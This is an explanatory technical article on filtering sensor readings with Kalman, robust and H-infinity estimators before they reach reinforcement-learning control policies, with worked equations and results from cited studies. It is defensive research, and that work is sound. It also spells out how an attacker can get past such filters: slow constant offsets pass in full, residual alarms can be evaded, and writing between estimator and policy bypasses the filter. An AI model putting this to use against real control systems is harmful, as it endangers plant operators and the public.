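# Filtering sensor readings before they reach a learned control policy

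## The control loop, the filter and the attacker

A feedback controller repeatedly reads sensors, computes an action and sends it to a machine, sometimes thousands of times a second. Engineers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to produce the rule that turns readings into actions. This rule, called the policy, is usually a neural network, and slightly falsified inputs can make it act badly. One possible protection, much older than such policies, is to place a state estimator, such as a Kalman filter, between the sensors and the policy. The policy then acts on a running estimate of what the physical system (the plant) is doing instead of directly on individual readings.

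### One loop, from sensor to pump

The control loop in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren, 2023) uses two identical laboratory water tanks, one above the other. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains through a small hole into the lower tank. The lower tank drains into a container. The task is to hold the water in the lower tank at a chosen level, the set point. Every two seconds, a sensor in each tank reports a noisy voltage proportional to the water level. The policy takes these readings and the set point and returns a pump voltage between 0 and 10 volts. This voltage affects the water levels that the sensors measure next.

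The two levels, $x_1$ above and $x_2$ below, make up the state: the set of quantities that, together with the input, determines how the plant evolves. Their model is

$$\dot{x}_1 = -\tfrac{a}{A}\sqrt{2gx_1} + cV, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \tfrac{a}{A}\sqrt{2gx_1} - \tfrac{a}{A}\sqrt{2gx_2}$$

where $V$ is the pump voltage, $a$ the area of each hole, $A$ the cross-section of each tank, $g$ gravity and $c$ the pump constant, 0.12 cm per second per volt. The lower level alone would not be a state, because its next value depends on how much water stands above it.

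Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected discounted return, $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$. Here $r$ is the reward at each step, which for the tank is minus the distance between level and set point, and $\gamma$ (0.99 for the tank) makes later rewards count a little less. The algorithm is not given the correct voltage, so it tries variations and shifts the weights towards those that earned more reward. The tank's network learned a correction to a crude proportional controller. In a companion paper, *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023) trained a policy on many simulated variants of the tank before running it on the real one. The objective does not directly limit how steeply the action may change with the reading.

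The crude controller alone changes the pump voltage by 2 volts per centimetre of error. If an attacker falsifies a reading so that the level appears 1 cm too low, the controller adds 2 volts, which puts roughly half a centimetre of extra water into the upper tank before the next reading. If the falsification continues, the real level rises while the reported level stays below the target.

### Why a chosen error does more than noise

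A common kind of policy network is piecewise affine, as *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes for a policy that balances a pole on a cart. Within each small region of inputs, the action is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose the weights are $w_i$ and each input may shift by at most ε. An attacker who knows the weights can match the sign of each shift to the sign of its weight, which moves the action by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. Random errors spread evenly over the same range mostly cancel, and their typical effect is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2/3}$. With $n$ equally weighted inputs, the attacker's effect is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical random one. That ratio is about 2.4 for the two water levels and about 34 for a simulated humanoid with 376 inputs. Unequal weights lower it. An attacker can also push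 the action the same way at every step, while noise tends to average out over successive steps.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the task and would exist without a neural network. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) points out that balancing a pole requires a strong reaction to slight changes of angle, so even ordinary noise can destabilise the cart if it is fed straight into the policy.

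Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, measured the gap between noise and attack on simulated walking robots. The figures are average total rewards over 50 episodes for policies with no special defence, with ε in scaled units:

| Simulated robot | ε | No perturbation | Random perturbation | Strongest attack |
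|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random perturbations barely change the reward. The humanoid seems to gain slightly, but the difference is well within the normal variation between episodes. Perturbations of the same maximum size cut the reward by at least three quarters when an attacker chooses them. To do this, the attacker needs full access to the policy network and must compute a new perturbation at every step.

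### The attack as a decision problem

The same paper gives the definition that most later work uses. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule $p$ for the probability of the next state given the present state and action. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker, a function $\nu$ that replaces the state $s$ at the policy's input:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\nu(s_t) - s_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

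The policy $\pi$ chooses its action from the falsified state, while the plant evolves from the true one. Under the last condition, no component may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget.

For a fixed policy, the worst attack is the solution to a standard recursion, so the worst-case return can be computed in principle. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing under attack, while a random policy still earns something. They also prove that in some problems no single policy is best in every state. They bound the loss of value by a constant times the largest change that an allowed perturbation can cause in the policy's action distribution. The change is measured in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far two probability distributions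 differ. The constant is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest one-step reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, while no loss can exceed 200 times it, so the bound is informative only when the action distribution changes by less than about 0.01. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to train smooth policies than as a guarantee.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still adopts the same budget, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts observation attacks among the most studied attacks. The attacker's knowledge varies more. An unaware attack uses only the policy and ignores any filter in front of it, while an adaptive attack targets both. For example, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes the attacker knows the true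 state in real time, the policy and every deployed defence.

The 2020 analysis assumes that $\nu$ depends only on the current state. This assumption matters a great deal once a filter enters the loop, because a filter has memory and the error that reaches the policy therefore depends on every falsified reading so far.

### Predict, compare, correct

Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, recommends estimating the state rather than using sensor readings directly because the readings are noisy and often cover only part of the state. If only the lower tank had a sensor, an estimator could still recover the upper tank's level from how fast the lower level changes.

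Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, published the standard method. It assumes a linear plant:

$$x_k = Fx_{k-1} + Gu_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = Hx_k + \eta_k$$

At step $k$, $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ is the action and $y_k$ is the vector of readings. The matrix $F$ advances the state by one step, $G$ gives the effect of the action, and $H$ converts a state into the readings it should produce. The random terms $w_k$ (disturbances to the plant) and $\eta_k$ (sensor noise) have mean zero and covariance matrices $Q$ and $R$, respectively, which give the size of the errors and how they vary together.

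Each cycle has two halves, which Matsinos (2016), in *The Kalman Filter*, derives line by line. The filter first predicts:

$$\hat{x}_{k|k-1} = F\hat{x}_{k-1|k-1} + Gu_k, \qquad P_{k|k-1} = FP_{k-1|k-1}F^\top + Q$$

A hat marks an estimate, the subscript $k|k-1$ means "for step $k$, using readings up to step $k-1$", $P$ is the covariance of the estimate's error, and $\top$ marks a transposed matrix. Then the reading arrives and the filter updates:

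$$\tilde{y}_k = y_k - H\hat{x}_{k|k-1}, \qquad \Sigma_k = HP_{k|k-1}H^\top + R, \qquad K_k = P_{k|k-1}H^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_{k|k} = \hat{x}_{k|k-1} + K_k\tilde{y}_k, \qquad P_{k|k} = (I - K_kH)P_{k|k-1}$$

The innovation $\tilde{y}_k$ is the difference between the reading and its predicted value, and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance the innovation should have if the model is right. The gain $K_k$ is the weight the filter gives to a new reading relative to its prediction, so a larger gain makes the estimate follow the readings more and the model less. $I$ is the identity matrix.

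Suppose the filter predicts a lower-tank level of 6.0 cm with error variance 0.04, and the sensor's noise variance is 0.12 (both in square centimetres). Then $\Sigma = 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16$ and the gain is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. A reading of 6.8 cm gives an innovation of 0.8 cm, and the estimate moves a quarter of the way, to 6.2 cm.

The formulas for $P$ and $K$ do not use the readings. The gain of a linear Kalman filter therefore does not fall when readings are abnormal, and anyone who knows the model and the noise settings can calculate it in advance. According to Matsinos, the filter is optimal when the dynamics are linear and known, the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and $Q$ and $R$ are known. An attacker's changes to the readings need not meet the noise conditions.

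### The alarm

The innovation also drives the usual alarm, a residual detector. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, describe the most common version, the chi-squared detector, for a filter that has settled to a constant gain. It reduces all the innovations at one step to a single number and compares that number with a threshold α:

$$z_k = \tilde{y}_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\tilde{y}_k, \qquad \text{alarm if } z_k > \alpha$$

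When there is no attack and the noise is Gaussian, $z_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. The designer can therefore pick a false-alarm rate and read α from that distribution, a procedure that *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) also describes. The innovation of 0.8 cm above gives $z = 0.64/0.16 = 4.0$. With one sensor, this value sets off an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate (threshold 3.84) but not at 1% (threshold 6.63).

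With two sensors and a reading every two seconds, a 1% false-alarm rate means 18 false alarms an hour. Cutting that to one a day requires raising the threshold α from 9.2 to about 21, which allows innovations about 50% larger to pass without an alarm. An alarm does not change the estimate unless the designer adds a response, such as discarding the reading.

Machine-learning papers mostly limit the imagined attacker by fixing ε, whereas papers on control security often limit the attacker to stealthy attacks, which keep the detector's alarm rate at or near its normal level. A perturbation within ε can still trip the alarm, and a slow falsification can grow well past ε without tripping it.

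### Other estimators

The square roots in the tank model make it nonlinear. An extended Kalman filter replaces $F$ and $H$ with nonlinear functions and recomputes their slopes around the latest estimate. An unscented filter passes a small, fixed pattern of points around the estimate through those functions, without computing slopes. McAllister and Rasmussen consider the extended filter adequate when the plant is nearly linear across the range of uncertainty, and the unscented filter the usual choice otherwise. A basic observer also predicts and corrects, but its designer sets the gain beforehand, so it doesn't keep recalculating $P$. A learned denoiser doesn't use a written plant model. It is a network that learns from examples to map a corrupted reading, or a recent sequence of them, to a plausible clean one.

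### Filter and policy in training

The easiest arrangement is to add a filter to a finished policy. The result is a certainty-equivalent policy, which was designed for the true state but treats the estimate it receives as exact. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, leave the policy's weights unchanged and put two learned networks in front of it. One detects abnormal observations, and the other replaces only those with cleaned versions. The policy keeps nearly all its normal performance because the denoiser rarely intervenes when there is no attack. Training also doesn't require exposing a real machine to attacks. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), which concerns small drones with degraded satellite navigation, presents run-time mechanisms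 in general as a complement to robust training or a substitute for it. However, McAllister and Rasmussen observe that a policy optimised for unfiltered control cannot take full advantage of a filter added only at execution.

Training the policy on the output of a fixed filter removes that mismatch. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a camera on an aircraft tracks a target, and a Kalman filter turns the noisy bounding box in the image into an estimate of the target's relative motion. The filter uses the same parameters in simulation, training and real flight, and the policy also receives a measure of confidence in the estimate. An attempt to train on the raw bounding box, with velocities computed from successive differences, did not converge to successful interception. Filtering can therefore determine whether training succeeds, but this result is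 not evidence about falsified readings.

Designers can also train the filter and policy together. McAllister and Rasmussen re-learn the filter's model of the plant after every trial and optimise the policy on predictions of the whole filtered loop. One variant of Xiong and colleagues' method does this partially, training the denoiser so that the frozen policy's action changes little under attack. Joint training fits the two components to each other most closely, but any later change to the sensors or the filter may require retraining.

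### Where an attacker can write

A false value can enter at the sensor, on the link from sensor to estimator, inside the estimator, on the link from estimator to policy, or on the link from policy to actuator. *Co-design for Security and Performance* (2019) models it as an addition to the measurement before it reaches the controller, $\bar{y}_k = y_k + \delta_k$. An attacker who can read $y_k$ can still substitute any value by choosing $\delta_k$ to cancel the true reading and add the false one.

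Each link's exposure depends on the installation. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Controlon EXL-50U* (2026) describes the control loop of the EXL-50U, an experimental fusion device. Magnetic signals arrive over a shared-memory network, the policy runs as a function inside the control system, and voltage commands leave over the same network, all within one millisecond. An intruder on that network might reach both the readings and the commands without touching the policy's input, which is passed in software.

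A filter can help only against falsification upstream of it. An attacker who writes to the link between estimator and policy bypasses the filter and can steer the plant without triggering the residual detector. The filter still receives genuine readings and the action the policy actually took, so its predictions remain correct. If the attacker instead tampers with the actuator command, the plant departs from the prediction and the innovations grow. This may trigger the alarm, but the filter cannot correct the command.

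The state-adversarial definition applies the perturbation to the policy's input. In the simulated robots above, that input is a vector of positions and velocities, much of which a real robot would have to get from an estimator. Taken literally, the attacker in those experiments has already got past the filter. *GUARDIAN* (2026) instead applies ε to the reading before it reaches a learned estimator, and computes the range of states that could have produced that reading. An experiment can test how well a filter protects the policy only if the readings are falsified before they reach the filter.

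## How much of a false reading a filter passes on, and how much it delays true ones

A filter passes only part of a false reading to the policy, but that part stays in the estimate until later corrections remove it. A plant with one state and one sensor is enough to calculate both effects:

$$x_{k+1} = ax_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = x_k + v_k$$

The number $a$ describes how the plant moves without control action. With $a = 0.9$, a deviation shrinks by 10% at each step, like a raised level in a draining tank returning to normal. With $a = 1$, it stays the same, like the position of a vehicle after it has been pushed along a flat road. With $a = 1.1$, it grows by 10% at each step, like the tilt of an unsupported pole. The disturbance $w$ has variance 0.01 and the sensor noise $v$ has variance 1. The figures for this example were calculated directly from the filter equations, not taken from a publication.

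### From one false reading to a constant offset

After some time the filter's gain stops changing. The variance of its prediction error, $P$, has then reached the value at which each prediction adds as much uncertainty as each update removes. Okajima (2026), in *LMI Optimization Based Multirate Steady-State Kalman Filter Design*, gives the general matrix equation. With one state and the variances above, it becomes

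$$P = \frac{a^2P}{P+1} + 0.01, \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+1}$$

For $a = 1$ this reduces to $P^2 - 0.01P - 0.01 = 0$, so $P \approx 0.105$ and $K \approx 0.095$. These values also satisfy $P = K + q$ from *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025), where $q$ is the ratio of the two variances, here 0.01.

Let $\delta_k$ be the amount by which the attacker changes the reading at step $k$, and $d_k$ the error that all the changes so far have caused in the estimate. The prediction multiplies the existing error by $a$. The update then keeps a fraction $1-K$ of it and adds a fraction $K$ of the new falsification:

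$$d_k = a(1-K)\,d_{k-1} + K\delta_k$$

The control actions cancel because they move the plant and the filter's prediction by the same amount. With $a = 1$, a single false reading therefore shifts the estimate by 9.5% of the reading's error, and the shift halves about every seven steps.

If the attacker adds the same offset $\delta$ to every reading, the error settles where $d_k = d_{k-1} = d$. Solving for it gives

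$$\frac{d}{\delta} = \frac{K}{1-a(1-K)}$$

For $a = 1$ the right-hand side is $K/K$, or 100%. The estimate has absorbed half of the offset after seven readings and 90% after about 23. If the falsification changes sign at every step, successive contributions mostly cancel. The minus sign in the denominator becomes a plus, and only 5% gets through. The same calculation for other plants and other rhythms gives the following shares, which compare the largest error in the estimate with the largest change to a reading:

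| Falsification | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reading | 4.3% | 9.5% | 21% |
| Alternating sign at every step | 2.3% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Sine wave, 10 steps per cycle | 7.2% | 16% | 35% |
| Sine wave, 100 steps per cycle | 28% | 85% | 148% |
| Constant offset | 31% | 100% | 163% |

A filter thus reduces fast perturbations much more than slow ones. The constant offset is also the worst attack possible when each reading can change by at most ε. The filter gives a reading from $j$ steps ago the weight $K[a(1-K)]^j$, which is always positive here, so an attacker has the most effect by shifting every reading by ε in the same direction. An unaware attack, designed against the policy network alone, may happen to change sign often, in which case the filter removes most of it, but an adaptive attacker would avoid those sign changes.

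Random noise is a poor substitute for such an attacker in tests. With $a = 1$, the filter cuts the standard deviation of independent sensor noise by 78%, but it eventually passes a constant offset in full. Adding the filter therefore widens the gap between the effects of noise and those of an attack, so a test with random perturbations would overstate how much the filter protects the policy.

### Why the plant matters more than the tuning

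Subtracting 1 from the constant-offset formula gives

$$\frac{d}{\delta} - 1 = \frac{(a-1)(1-K)}{1-a(1-K)}$$

For any working filter with a gain below 1, both $1-K$ and the denominator are positive, so the sign depends only on $a$. If deviations in the plant die out on their own, the filter weakens a constant offset. If they persist, the whole offset eventually gets through at any gain, and a smaller gain only makes the attacker wait longer. If they grow, the filter amplifies the offset.

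The prediction step causes the amplification. With $a = 1.1$, the filter's model enlarges the error already in the estimate by 10% at each step, as it would a real deviation. The correction removes only part of any excess over the falsification. The error passes the size of the falsification at the eighth reading and settles at 163% of it, so a linear policy acting on the estimate ends up 63% further from its target than the same policy acting on raw readings. Heavier filtering increases the amplification. If the designer assumes an almost perfect model by setting the process variance close to zero, the gain falls from 0.21 to 0.17, and the error caused by a constant offset rises from 163% to 191% of that offset.

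For $a = 0.9$, the filter passes on only 31% of a false reading, mainly because it makes so little use of the sensor. Even without measurements, this plant's state strays from zero with a standard deviation of only 0.23. The filter's estimate has an error of 0.21, so it is only slightly more accurate than assuming the state is always zero. The filter also passes on only 31% of a genuine change that its model omits, such as a lasting leak.

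Real estimators have several states and sensors, and an extended Kalman filter recalculates its gain as it runs, so these percentages don't apply to them directly. The effects of speed and of the plant's own stability should be broadly the same, because they come from the cycle of prediction and correction.

### Less noise, more lag

With $a = 1$ and no attack, the error of a single reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the error of the estimate has one of about 0.31. The smaller error comes with a delay. If the true state starts to climb by a fixed amount per step for a reason that the model does not include, the estimate climbs at the same rate but stays $(1-K)/K$, or about 9.5, steps behind. That would be 19 seconds at the water tanks' two-second interval, and under 10 milliseconds in a loop that runs a thousand times a second. If the model is accurate, the estimate does not lag behind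 changes that the policy's own actions cause, because the filter includes those actions in its prediction.

The 0.31 combines two errors that add as squares. Sensor noise that gets through the filter contributes a standard deviation of 0.22, and lag behind the plant's random movements contributes 0.21. A larger gain would raise the first and lower the second. At a gain of 0.5, the estimate trails a ramp by one step, but 58% of the noise's standard deviation gets through. At a gain of 0.02, only 10% gets through, but the estimate trails by 49 steps. For small gains, halving the noise that gets through roughly quadruples the lag.

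Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes*, describe the same compromise in estimating how often events occur. They show that a steady one-state Kalman filter with $a = 1$ is identical to exponential smoothing, in which a reading's weight falls by a constant factor with each step. The time constant is $-\Delta t/\ln(1-K)$, where $\Delta t$ is the interval between readings and $K$ is the gain. For a gain of 0.095, that is ten steps.

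Qin and colleagues also reduce the lag by adding the rate of change to the filter's state, so that the filter extrapolates a trend. This helps the filter follow false ramps as much as true ones. It also lets an attacker move the estimate by more than ε. Let $h_j$ be the weight that the estimate gives to a reading $j$ steps old. To follow a constant level exactly, the weights must add up to 1. To follow a ramp without lag, the sum of $j\,h_j$ must be zero, which requires negative weights on some older readings unless the filter just copies the latest reading. With negative weights, the absolute values add up to more than 1, and the attacker can exploit this by giving the error in each reading the same sign as that reading's weight.

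A filter can also vary the weight with the reading. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (2025) adapts the weights of the model and the measurements to limit the effect of outliers, and notes a trade-off between fast response and robustness to them. Such a filter should cope well with one absurd value, but a slow falsification need not contain any outliers. An offset that an attacker introduces gradually, as considered in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), is also harder to detect at the start.

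### Designing the filter for the worst case

The Kalman filter minimises the average squared error under ordinary noise. A designer can instead minimise the error that remains after an attacker has done their worst. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, set this up for a fixed window of readings. Let $Y$ be all the readings in the window, stacked into one vector, and let the matrix $L$ contain the weights that turn them into an estimate of the state $x_k$. The adversarially robust filter solves

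$$\min_L \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \|x_k - L(Y+\delta)\|_2^2\right]$$

For each random outcome of state and noise, the attacker picks the most damaging perturbation $\delta$. The designer picks the weights that minimize the average error under these attacks. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker is strong: it knows the true state and the noise when it chooses $\delta$. The budget ε limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole window, whereas most reinforcement-learning work limits the change to each reading.

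For neural networks, researchers usually have to search for a bad perturbation and hope that no worse one exists. Here they can calculate the worst one exactly. Let $b = x_k - LY$ be the error without an attack. The attacker then maximises $\|b - L\delta\|^2$ inside a ball of radius ε. Maximising a function that curves upwards is usually hard, but this problem has one quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint, and for that combination the conditions for a global maximum are known. A singular value decomposition splits $L$ into independent directions, each of which stretches a perturbation by a factor $\sigma_i$. If $b_i$ is the existing error in the corresponding direction of the estimate, the worst perturbation has the components

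$$\delta_i = -\frac{\sigma_i b_i}{\lambda - \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2b_i^2}{(\lambda-\sigma_i^2)^2} = \varepsilon^2$$

The attacker thus favours directions in which the filter amplifies strongly and the estimate is already wrong. The sum falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises above the largest $\sigma_i^2$, so a simple numerical search finds the one correct $\lambda$. In the special case where the sum cannot reach $\varepsilon^2$, the attacker puts the rest of the budget into the most amplified direction. The designer's problem is convex in $L$, so stochastic gradient descent converges to the best filter if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

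### Bounds on the damage

Zhang and colleagues also bound the mean squared error that the attack adds, for any choice of weights:

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top b\|_2 + \varepsilon^2\lambda_{\min}(L^\top L) \;\le\; \text{added error} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top b\|_2 + \varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}(L^\top L)$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The terms in the bounds come from expanding $\|b - L\delta\|^2$. The cross term is largest when the attacker aligns the perturbation with the existing error, which gives $2\varepsilon\|L^\top b\|$. The squared term is the error the perturbation would cause by itself. The two bounds differ only in this squared term, so they are nearly equal for small $\varepsilon$. A window normally contains more readings than the state has components, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is normally zero.

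When the filter estimates a single quantity, the upper bound is exact, so it applies directly to the scalar example. Measured by mean squared error, the filter is a strong defence in this example. With $a = 1$, a long window and ε = 1, the attack raises the filter's error from 0.095 to 0.26. Without a filter, the same attack on the latest reading raises the error from 1 to 3.6.

The budget explains much of the difference from the constant offset, which passed at 100%. Under a limit on the whole window, an offset of size $s$ over $n$ readings uses up $s\sqrt{n}$ of the budget, so an offset that lasts longer has to be smaller. However, an intruder who controls a sensor can usually falsify the next reading as easily as the last. A limit per reading seems the better model of that intruder, and the window budget probably makes the filter look safer than it would be against such an intruder.

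### Observability as a limit

Some plants are harder to protect than others because their readings contain little information about part of the state. The observability gramian measures this. In the notation of the first filter equations, with $F$ for the plant's dynamics and $H$ for the sensors, it is

$$W = \sum_{t=0}^{N} (F^t)^\top H^\top H F^t$$

If the plant starts in state $x_0$ and there is no noise or control action, $x_0^\top W x_0$ equals the sum of the squared readings up to step $N$. A small eigenvalue of $W$ means that a large change in some combination of the state variables barely alters the readings. To recover that combination, the estimator has to multiply small differences between readings by large weights, which also amplifies small falsifications. For example, if only the lower water tank has a sensor, an attacker could distort the estimate of the upper tank's level by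 slightly altering successive readings from the lower tank.

For the standard Kalman filter, Zhang and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the added error. The lower bound increases as the overall size of the gramian shrinks, and the upper bound decreases as its smallest eigenvalue grows. A plant that is hard to observe in every direction is therefore certain to be vulnerable, while one with a single hidden direction might be. Both bounds assume equally strong noise in all directions and a plant that only rotates and uniformly shrinks its state, though an appendix extends them to general linear plants.

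A simpler lower bound shows what the designer can influence. The added error is at least

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\varepsilon\sigma_v}{\sqrt{n}}\,\|L\|_F^2$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise, $n$ the number of state variables and $\|L\|_F^2$ the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights lower this minimum, but the designer can shrink them only so far before the estimate stops following the plant. A better-placed or additional sensor raises observability without that sacrifice, provided the attacker does not control it too.

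### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on plants with two state variables and a sensor for only one of them. In one plant the state rotates, so the hidden variable gradually turns into the measured one. Slowing the rotation from about 18 to 11 and then 8 degrees per step lowered the smallest eigenvalue of the gramian from 1.22 to 0.81 and 0.58. With ε = 0.5, the achievable error rose both with and without an attack, and the trade-off between the two worsened.

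For the second plant, the estimator had to reconstruct the initial position and velocity from measurements of position alone. A coupling parameter between 0.1 and about 3.2 sets how strongly velocity affects the next position. When the coupling was weak, the robust estimator had a much lower error under attack than the standard one. As the coupling increased, the plant became more observable and this advantage shrank. Hardening the estimator therefore helps most on plants that are difficult to observe, where its drawbacks are also greatest.

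A neural network trained against attacks had roughly the same trade-off between normal error and error under attack as the linear filter. The network had two layers of ten neurons, and the researchers used 100 steps of gradient ascent to find each perturbation. Gradient ascent may miss the worst perturbation, so the network's true error under attack could be higher. The test was small and used a linear plant with Gaussian noise, where a linear filter is hard to beat, so it is weak evidence about large denoisers on strongly nonlinear plants.

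The last simulation compared four filters on a plant with and without sensor drift. The robust filter used a ten-step horizon and a budget of 0.75. The drift was a sine wave with a ten-step cycle and a peak of 1, about three times the standard deviation of the sensor noise. The standard Kalman filter was the most accurate without drift. With drift, the robust filter did substantially better than the Kalman filter and slightly better than a mixed design that the researchers had tuned for this case.

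That is encouraging because the drift's norm over one cycle is about 2.2, three times the budget they designed the filter for. But the drift was a fixed wave that reversed direction every five steps, not an attack computed against the filter. In the scalar example with $a = 1$, the filter passes only 16% of a ten-step wave, so a slower drift would have been a harder test.

### Why a hardened filter is less accurate in normal use

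By definition, the Kalman filter has the lowest mean squared error of any linear filter under ordinary noise. Any change that makes it harder to attack therefore cannot improve its normal accuracy. In the window problem, the change mostly reduces the weights, so the filter responds less to each reading, including true ones.

In the scalar example with $a = 1$, suppose the designer deliberately sets the filter's sensor noise variance to 4 when the true variance is 1. The gain falls from 0.095 to 0.049. Under the window attack with ε = 1, the lower gain reduces the mean squared error by about 9%, from 0.255 to 0.233. Without an attack, it raises the error by 26%, from 0.095 to 0.120, and doubles the lag behind a ramp to 19.5 steps. A constant offset still reaches the estimate in full, but takes 14 readings instead of seven to get halfway.

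Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extend the analysis to filters that run indefinitely and to attackers who can disturb the plant as well as the readings. They derive upper and lower bounds on how much accuracy the robust filter loses in normal operation. For a scalar plant with $a = 0.9$, this loss grew as they weakened the sensor's response to the state. The lower bound followed the true loss closely. The upper bound had the right shape but was several orders of magnitude too high, so a designer can use the upper bound to compare plants but not to predict the loss in any one of them. When a simulated controller balanced a pole using visual feedback, lowering the point the camera fixed on also made the pole harder to observe and the trade-off between performance and robustness steeper.

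### H-infinity filters

An older worst-case design, the H-infinity (H∞) filter, makes no assumption about noise statistics. It minimises the worst-case estimation error against unknown disturbances (*Estimation-Aware Reachability*, 2026). Its equations look like the Kalman filter's, but the equation for $P$ has an additional positive term, which makes $P$ larger and so increases the gain. *Robust Dynamic CPU Resource Provisioning in Virtualized Servers* (2018), which applies both filters to the control of computing capacity, notes that the H∞ filter therefore relies more on the measurement and less on the model. In an example from *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020), the two Kalman gains are 0.69 and 1.52, and the H∞ gains are 1.44 and 4.59.

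The H∞ filter guards against disturbances to the plant as well as to the sensors. The best protection against an unpredictable plant is to weight the sensor readings heavily, which is the opposite of what a filter needs to do against a single false reading.

*Regret-Optimal Filtering for Prediction and Estimation* (Sabag and Hassibi, 2021) compares the Kalman and H∞ filters on a scalar plant with $a = 0.9$ and equally strong plant and sensor disturbances. The Kalman filter has a mean squared error of 0.60, and in the worst case its total squared error is 1.27 times the total squared disturbance. The H∞ filter has a mean squared error of 0.94 and a worst-case ratio of 0.99. Using the raw reading as the estimate would give 1 on both measures, so the H∞ filter improves only slightly on the raw reading on this plant. The Kalman filter's worst case occurs at low frequencies, which is consistent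 with its weakness against slow falsification.

Several designs fall between these extremes. Sabag and Hassibi's filter minimises how far it falls short of an ideal filter that also has future readings, and scores 0.65 and 1.10. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024) presents a filter that guards against errors in the assumed noise distribution. Its frequency response also lies between those of the Kalman and H∞ filters.

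Okajima simulates a car with more realistic sensors, which report its satellite position once a second and its wheel speed ten times a second. The Kalman filter applies a gain of 0.28 to the satellite position, while a design that minimises the worst-case error applies a gain of 1.00. If an attacker shifted one satellite position by 10 metres, the Kalman filter's position estimate would move by 2.8 metres and the worst-case design's by 10. The worst-case design would also recover sooner, because its slowest-fading error shrinks by about 35% every tenth of a second, compared with 3% for the Kalman filter.

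## What theory says about a policy acting on an estimate

A policy can treat a state estimate as exact and still be optimal, even though the estimate contains some error, if the plant is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic. In this problem, known as LQG (linear, quadratic, Gaussian), the best possible controller is the one that would be best with access to the true state, acting on the Kalman filter's estimate instead. Control theorists call this the separation principle, because a designer can work out the filter and the controller separately.

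### Why the estimation error drops out

Szita and Lőrincz (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation and LQ Control Converges*, prove the principle for a controller that learns by reinforcement. Let one step cost $x^\top Mx + u^\top Nu$, where $M$ and $N$ set the price of deviations and of large actions, and let $x^\top\Pi x$ be the learner's current formula for all later costs. The true state is the estimate plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. With $F$ and $G$ as in the Kalman filter's model, the best action minimises the expected value of

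$$u^\top Nu + (F\hat{x} + Fe + Gu)^\top\,\Pi\,(F\hat{x} + Fe + Gu)$$

Multiplying this out gives some terms that contain $e$ once. They average to zero, because the Kalman filter's error has mean zero whatever the readings were. The term $e^\top F^\top\Pi Fe$ does not average to zero, but it does not contain $u$, so no choice of action can change it. That leaves

$$u = -(N + G^\top\Pi G)^{-1}G^\top\Pi F\,\hat{x}$$

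which is the formula for a known state with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. The estimation error still raises the cost, but the controller cannot reduce that cost by acting differently. The actions do not affect the size of future errors either, because the filter's gain and error covariance are fixed in advance.

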